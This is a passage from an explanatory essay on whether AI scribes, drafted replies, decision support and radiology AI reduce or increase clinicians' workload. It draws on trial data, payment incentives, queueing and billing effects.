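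If the decline had stopped by itself, the estimate would be 12.3 points or less, and the simple comparison shows no clear increase in visits overall. It is quite possible that the dip was temporary. Patients might, for example, have seen the specialist less for a year and then returned to their usual pattern. The straight line also fits the earlier data imperfectly. Rashidi and colleagues calculate that their conclusion about the average effect holds only if the slope of the trend changes by less than about 2 points per half-year. The study is therefore weak evidence that the device increased visits, and somewhat better evidence that it did not reduce them by much.

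Studies of medical devices and health information show mixed effects on the use of care. Patients who started using continuous glucose monitors had fewer outpatient visits but more telephone contacts. A home diagnostic device raised primary care use by 12% but reduced use of more intensive care, and total spending didn't rise. One study found that better access to health information lowered demand for doctor's visits. People who use automated insulin delivery also have fewer emergency visits and hospital stays, so extra visits to a specialist might save clinicians time elsewhere.

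An insulin device differs from a chatbot in ways that make extra visits more likely with the device. A specialist has to prescribe the device and remains responsible for monitoring it, and Italian patients pay nothing for most of their diabetes care. A chatbot needs no prescription, and a doctor can review its answer about tingling fingers only if the patient brings it up.

The balance between staff time saved and staff time added is closer for AI tools that track an illness over time and send their findings to a clinic. A program that reads a patient's blood pressure every day could answer many questions that used to need an appointment, but each abnormal reading might also need a reply. If 500 patients each produced one alert a month and a nurse spent five minutes on each alert, the clinic would have about 42 hours of extra work. To save time overall, the program would have to prevent at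 least 167 fifteen-minute visits that month, or about one for every three patients.

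## What happens to the time AI saves clinicians

A doctor who finishes her notes 20 minutes early could go home, spend an extra minute with each patient or see one more patient. Her employer could also respond by hiring fewer clinicians. Clinicians' total hours fall only if she goes home or her employer cuts hiring. The best evidence on which of these happens comes from studies of AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the note.

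### Minutes saved by AI scribes

In late 2024, researchers at UCLA randomly assigned 238 physicians to one of two AI scribes or to their usual way of writing notes (*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, 2025). Over two months, one scribe, Nabla, cut the time physicians spent on notes by 9.5% relative to the control group (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). The other, Microsoft's DAX Copilot, had no clear effect.

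Nabla saved only about 23 seconds per note, or less than eight minutes over a day of 20 visits. Its users' time per note fell by 41 seconds, from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49, but the comparison group also got 18 seconds faster, according to 24x7's *Evidence grows AI scribe accuracy concerns remain*. Physicians used Nabla in just 29.5% of visits. If it made no difference to the other visits, it saved about 78 seconds in each visit where they used it (23 / 0.295).

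*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) found a larger effect among 66 clinicians in Wisconsin. The scribe saved about 20 minutes of note-writing per eight-hour day, with an interval from 15 to 26 minutes. These clinicians had agreed beforehand to use it, and typically did so for about 70% of their notes, which may explain much of the difference from UCLA. Their work outside clinic hours fell by 11 minutes a day, but the interval for that estimate just reaches zero.

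Scribes seem to relieve clinicians more than the time saved would explain. At UCLA, work exhaustion fell by 0.32 points on a four-point scale among DAX users, who saved no clear amount of time, and by 0.23 points among Nabla users. In Wisconsin, 56% of clinicians had high work exhaustion at the start and 35% did with the scribe. Professional fulfilment did not rise significantly in the published analysis, according to Consultant360. In both trials clinicians knew whether they had a scribe, so some of the improvement may come from their expectations.

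Clinicians' own estimates of the time they save are unreliable. In the pilot described in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, computer logs showed 13.6 minutes a day less spent on notes, or a little over an hour a week, while most clinicians reported saving hours a week outside clinic. (The survey covered everyone in the pilot, whereas the logs covered only frequent users.)

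### Where the minutes went

The largest study, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026), followed 8,581 clinicians, 1,809 of whom got an AI scribe, at five American academic health systems between 2023 and 2025. It compared how clinicians with and without a scribe changed over that period. For every eight hours of scheduled patient care, those with a scribe spent 16 minutes less on notes and 13 minutes less on the electronic record as a whole. They also had 0.49 more visits a week than expected (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.81). Their work outside scheduled hours did not clearly change.

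The extra half-visit a week may have used up all the time the scribe saved. Before they got the scribe, these clinicians had 28.2 visits a week. If a visit takes 30 minutes, that is about 14 scheduled hours, so the scribe saved them roughly 24 minutes of record work a week. They did nearly an hour of record work for each scheduled hour, so the extra half-visit would take about 15 minutes with the patient and 13 minutes of record work, or 28 minutes in all. The length of a visit doesn't affect the comparison, because the time saved and the time added are both proportional to it.

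The interval for extra visits is wide, implying anywhere from 10 to 46 minutes a week. Some of those visits may have filled gaps in the schedule when the clinician was at work anyway. The clinicians also chose to adopt the scribe, so they may have differed from their colleagues in other ways. Visits fell in both groups over the study, so "extra" visits here means that visits fell less among clinicians with a scribe.

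Reported effects on the number of visits vary between health systems. Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, estimated 0.80 extra visits a week at UCSF, which didn't require physicians to see more patients in return for a scribe. UCSF was also one of the five systems in the larger study, so the two estimates overlap. Becker's Physician Leadership's *AI scribes boost RVUs, but may increase costs* reports that appointments per day rose by 6% at a Florida health system after it introduced scribes, but that figure has no comparison group. Healthcare Innovation's *Providence Continues to Measure Impact of Ambient AI on Its Clinicians* reports that Providence, another American health system, found no link between scribe use and appointments per day.

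AI scribes have hardly changed the length of consultations. Tan and Heng (2026), in *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, had observers time 169 consultations with nine clinicians in Singapore. Documentation took 4.5 minutes with the scribe and 5.3 without. Clinicians made eye contact with the patient for 77% of the consultation with the scribe and 70% without, but neither the length of the consultation nor the total time per patient changed significantly. In Spain, consultations averaged 15.0 minutes with a scribe and 14.7 without, according to *Real-world evaluation of an ambient AI scribe in Spanish outpatient care*.

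Clinicians may spend some of the saved time reading longer notes. *Ambient scribe in general practice* found that notes took 43 seconds less per consultation, but the plan section of the note was 57% longer. A newer study, *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (Wong, 2026), found the same pattern. If three colleagues later read a note and each takes 15 seconds longer, the extra 45 seconds cancels out the 43-second saving.

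The clearest staffing cut so far has been among virtual scribes, people who listen remotely and type clinicians' notes. As the Wisconsin health system expanded its AI scribe to 556 clinicians, the number of clinicians using a virtual scribe fell from 250 to 35. Afshar and Baumann put the saving at $4.4 million. AI replaced support staff there, and the clinicians' hours may hardly have changed.

### How payment affects the use of saved time

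Suppose an AI scribe frees 30 minutes a day for a doctor who sees 20 patients. Under fee-for-service, the practice is paid for each visit, so it could use the time to add a visit and earn, say, another $200. Giving each patient an extra minute and a half instead would bring in nothing more, unless it justified a higher bill.

Under capitation, a practice gets a fixed sum per patient per year, so an extra visit earns it nothing. It can profit from the saved time by taking on more patients or by employing fewer clinicians for the same patients. It may also let its doctors go home earlier, which could pay for itself if fewer of them resign. A salaried doctor in a public clinic earns the same however the saved time is used, but the clinic's managers usually want to use it to shorten a waiting list.

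In Shryock's interview *Why fee-for-service could push AI's health care costs up, not down* (2026), Caroline Pearson argues that whether AI lowers costs will depend on payment models. Pearson directs the Peterson Health Technology Institute, a non-profit that evaluates medical technology. According to Medical Economics, the institute argues that paying practices by fee-for-service could reward extra billable activity, while capitation may fail to reward AI that makes patients healthier.

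Three physicians who work on health technology debated whether the time AI saves doctors will go to patients at HLTH, an industry conference, in November 2026. Haider Warraich, a cardiologist who also works for ARPA-H, an American government agency that funds health research, doubted that health systems would let doctors spend the saved time with patients. "What is the incentive for that?" he asked, according to Health Data Management's *Doctors disagree on whether AI's time savings will reach patients* (2026).

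Carolyn Jasik of Verily Health, a technology company, expected AI to bring doctors closer to their patients by taking over paperwork. But Jasik agreed that the payment system is an obstacle, and predicted that some patients would pay extra for a doctor's time while others went without. Ami Bhatt of WHOOP, which makes wearable health monitors, suggested that if AI supported patients between visits, doctors could give the freed appointments to people whose conditions were getting worse.

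The measurements support a modest version of Jasik's view. Doctors in Singapore looked at their patients more without being paid to, because eye contact doesn't lengthen a visit. Longer conversations would cost a fee-for-service practice money, and none of these studies found that scribes made visits clearly longer, so Warraich seems to be right on that point so far.

An employer may also want extra visits to pay for the software. Rotenstein and colleagues estimate that an AI scribe brought in about $167 per clinician per month, which may be less than the subscription costs. A commentary on their study, quoted in The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds*, warns that health systems could waste the benefits of the saved time if they rely on extra visits. It suggests they should also count the money they save when fewer clinicians leave.

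### A clinic with a queue

A waiting list can keep clinicians' hours constant for months after visits get shorter. Suppose a clinic's salaried doctors together see patients for 60 hours a week, which is enough for 180 visits of 20 minutes. The clinic gets 180 appointment requests a week, and 540 people are already waiting, so the wait is three weeks.

An AI tool then cuts each visit to 18 minutes. The doctors can now see 200 patients a week, and the queue shrinks by 20 a week.

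| | Visits a week | Hours a week | People waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 180 | 60 | 540 |
| Weeks 1 to 27 | 200 | 60 | Falls by 20 a week |
| After week 27 | 180 | 54 | 0 |
| If the shorter wait attracts 20 more requests a week | 200 | 60 | Stops falling |

A researcher who studied this clinic for six months would correctly conclude that AI had increased visits by 11% and left doctors' hours unchanged. But the extra visits would come from a backlog that AI didn't create. In the seventh month, hours would fall by a tenth if managers let the doctors work less and the shorter wait hadn't attracted many new patients.

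This complicates the findings on scribes, because most of the studies lasted a few months. Rotenstein and colleagues' estimates are most reliable for the first five months after a clinician got the scribe. If the clinicians had waiting lists, some of the extra visits may have come from the backlog.

### Higher bills for similar visits

Scribes can also raise a practice's income without adding visits. American doctors bill each visit at one of several levels of complexity, and a fuller note can justify a higher level. This is upcoding if the bill exaggerates the care, but the higher bill may be accurate if doctors used to leave things out of their notes.

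At UCSF, physicians with a scribe billed 1.81 more relative value units (RVUs), the points American insurers use to set fees, each week. If an average visit is worth 1.5 RVUs, the 0.80 extra visits a week account for 1.2 of the additional RVUs, and higher billing per visit accounts for the other 0.6. Holmgren and colleagues could not tell whether the increase reflected more care, more accurate billing or upcoding.

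At Providence, RVUs rose by about seven with no extra appointments. A Providence researcher interpreted this as doctors providing more services per patient, such as tests and referrals. If so, scribes created more work for laboratories and specialists. If the increase came from fuller notes instead, it did not reflect more clinical work.

Billing levels were rising before AI scribes became common. Trilliant Health's *Increased outpatient coding intensity following hospital adoption of AI enabled scribing* looked at six health systems that adopted AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed as highly complex rose by 12 to 20 percentage points for new patients and by 7 to 12 points for established ones. But the rules for choosing a billing level changed in 2021, and much of the period came before AI scribes were widely used. Insurers and health systems agree that billing intensity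 has gone up, according to Axios, though good data for 2025 were still not available in April 2026.

Insurers, which have a financial interest in the result, give higher estimates. *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher Health Care Costs* (Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, 2026) attributes up to $2.3 billion of spending to more aggressive billing with AI. At some hospitals, diagnoses of anaemia after childbirth rose quickly without the expected rise in treatment. *Hospitals say they're losing the AI billing war* (Emerson, 2026) reports that a September update put the added cost at $942 million through 2025.

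The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the accusation unsubstantiated and objects that some insurers use automated tools to cut payments without reading the patient's record. Hospitals then have to appeal, which takes staff time. A dispute over AI-written notes can therefore create administrative work even if the patient's care hasn't changed.

### Care that doctors recommend

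Doctors can fill the time they save by asking patients to come back more often. If a doctor sees 400 people with high blood pressure every six months, for 15 minutes each time, seeing them every four months instead would add 400 visits, or 100 hours, a year. That is more than the 20 minutes a day saved in the Wisconsin trial, which comes to about 73 hours over 220 working days.

More frequent checks might be good for these patients. They would count as supplier-induced demand only if the doctor recommended them for the income and patients who knew as much as the doctor would not choose them. Such demand depends on what the doctor earns, so it can occur even when care is free to the patient. The RAND elasticity measures how patients respond to price, so we can't use it to predict how doctors would respond to an empty appointment.

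Doctors respond to how they are paid. For a 1987 paper, *Physician Reimbursement by Salary or Fee-for-Service*, Gerald Hickson and colleagues randomly assigned trainee paediatricians to a salary or a fee per visit. Over nine months, children whose doctor earned fees made 2.70 visits on average, compared with 2.21 for children whose doctor earned a salary. But most of the extra visits were check-ups, so informed parents might have wanted them too.

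Childbirth provides stronger evidence of inducement. American birth rates fell by 13.5% between 1970 and 1982, which threatened obstetricians' incomes. *Physician Financial Incentives and Cesarean Section Delivery* (Jonathan Gruber and Maria Owings, 1996) found that caesareans, which paid better than normal births, increased most in the states where births fell most. *Physicians Treating Physicians* (Erin Johnson and Marit Rehavi, 2016) found that physician mothers were almost 10% less likely to have a caesarean than similar mothers. It also found that doctors' financial incentives had a large effect on whether other mothers had caesareans, but a relatively small effect for physicians.

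Some of the older evidence that doctors create demand for their own services was weak. Areas with more surgeons had more operations, but surgeons may also settle where patients need them. *Physician-Induced Demand for Childbirths* (Dranove and Wehner, 1994) applied the standard statistical test for induced demand to births. The test seemed to show that obstetricians cause women to have babies, so it was probably detecting something other than induced demand.

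Inducement is also hard to separate from doctors' ordinary willingness to do more work for more pay. Jeffrey Clemens and Joshua Gottlieb (2014) found in *Do Physicians' Financial Incentives Affect Medical Treatment and Patient Health?* that a 2% increase in what Medicare paid led to about 3% more care. Patients might have agreed to all the extra care if they had known as much as their doctors.

A doctor with a three-week queue doesn't need to induce demand, because people are already waiting for every appointment. Inducement is a greater risk when AI frees time for doctors who are paid per visit and have gaps in their schedule.

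### Drafted replies and decision support

In early tests, AI-drafted replies to patients' messages saved little or no time. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale et al., 2024) studied physicians at the University of California, San Diego, who were given drafts. Their time spent reading rose by 21.8% and their replies became 17.9% longer, while the time they spent replying did not change.

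Reading takes longer because the doctor has to check the draft as well as the patient's message. If a message takes 30 seconds to read and 150 seconds to answer, the extra reading adds about 7 seconds. The draft saves time overall only if it cuts the time to answer by more than 4%, which seems achievable if the draft is good.

In a five-week pilot at Stanford, Patricia Garcia and colleagues (2024) found that clinicians used about 20% of the drafts. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* reports no change in reading or writing time, although the clinicians felt less burdened and less exhausted. Both studies tested models from 2023, and clinicians would probably accept more drafts from current ones. If doctors trusted the drafts enough to send many after only a glance, they could save much more time, but mistakes could also do much more harm.

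Decision-support software, which suggests diagnoses or checks a clinician's plan, affects workload mainly through what the clinician does next. Xiaoxi Yao and colleagues (2021) ran a randomised trial with 22,641 patients of American primary care teams. An AI program read routine heart tracings and warned some clinicians when the heart might be pumping weakly. About 6% of patients had a positive result. Among these, 49.6% had a heart ultrasound and 19.5% were diagnosed with a weak heart if the clinician saw the warning, compared with 38.1% and 14.5% if the clinician did not.

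For every 600 patients with a positive result, the program led to about 69 more scans and 30 more diagnoses. That is a good yield, but it also means more work for the people who do the scans and treat the patients. Across all patients, including those with normal results, the share who had scans rose from 18.2% to 19.2%, which could be due to chance.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Robert Korom and colleagues, 2025) tested a language model that reviews clinicians' decisions during the visit. Across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics in Kenya, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Fewer errors could prevent later visits, and reading each warning takes time during the current one, but the error rates don't measure either effect.

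The review *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (2026) rates the broader evidence on decision support and workload as very low in certainty. It cites one study in which sepsis alerts increased clinicians' workload and another in which software that marks suspicious areas on medical images did the same.

### Radiology

Radiologists are the standard example of professionals who became busier despite AI. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that medical schools should stop training them, because AI would read scans better within five or ten years. Nine years later, American programmes offered a record 1,208 training places in radiology, according to Deena Mousa's *AI Isn't Replacing Radiologists* (2025). Mousa reports that radiologists earned $520,000 on average in 2025, over 48% more than in 2015. (Consumer prices rose by roughly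 36% over the same period, so the real increase was about 9%.)

These figures show that AI had not replaced radiologists by 2025. People sometimes also cite them as proof that AI raises demand for experts, but to establish that, we would need to know how quickly scanning would have grown without AI.

Scanning was growing rapidly before AI arrived. Rebecca Smith-Bindman and colleagues (2019) analysed 135 million scans in *Trends in Use of Medical Imaging in US Health Care Systems and in Ontario, Canada, 2000–2016*. The table shows yearly scans per 1,000 people aged 65 or over.

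| | 2000 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| CT, United States | 204 | 428 |
| CT, Ontario | 161 | 409 |
| MRI, United States | 62 | 139 |
| MRI, Ontario | 13 | 89 |

American regulators began clearing imaging software based on modern AI around 2017, so AI can't explain this growth. Population ageing can't explain most of it, because these are rates among older people. Wider insurance can't either, since nearly everyone over 65 already had public coverage in both places. The most likely causes are faster scanners, new uses of imaging and doctors ordering scans more readily.

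Ageing will matter more in future. Eric Christensen and colleagues at the Neiman Institute, which studies the economics of radiology, projected in 2025 that imaging use in the United States would rise 17% to 27% by 2055, depending on the type of scan. Most of that increase would come from a larger and older population, and all of it could happen without AI.

AI reduces the time radiologists spend on some tasks. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. Kristina Lång and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned about 80,000 women to this standard double reading or to a system in which AI decided which mammograms needed a second reader. Radiologists did 46,345 readings with AI and 83,231 without, a reduction of 44%. At 50 readings an hour, that saves about 740 hours.

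The AI group also had 44 more women called back for tests and 41 more cancers found. If each extra recall took two hours of staff time, about 650 hours of the saving would remain, or 16 hours for each extra cancer. Treating a cancer takes clinicians longer than that. But many of these cancers would have needed treatment later anyway, possibly at a more advanced stage, so workload could rise or fall in the long run.

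AI can raise the number of scans if it lets a hospital scan more people on the same machine, or if it finds abnormalities that need another scan. Faster reading alone is less likely to raise it, because the doctor who orders a CT scan doesn't pay for the radiologist's time, and an insured patient pays the same charge however long the reading takes. So *f* in the earlier formula for clinicians' hours is close to zero except where patients are waiting for results, and the Jevons argument hardly applies.

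Radiologists can therefore become more productive and still get busier if the number of scans grows for unrelated reasons. Jonathan Huang and colleagues (2025) found that AI-drafted reports cut the time per X-ray at a Chicago hospital system by 15.5%, from 189 seconds to 160. If AI cut the time per CT scan by the same proportion, an 18% rise in the number of scans would return radiologists to their old reading hours. CT use among older Americans grew by about 4.7% a year between 2000 and 2016, and at that rate an 18% rise would take less than four years.
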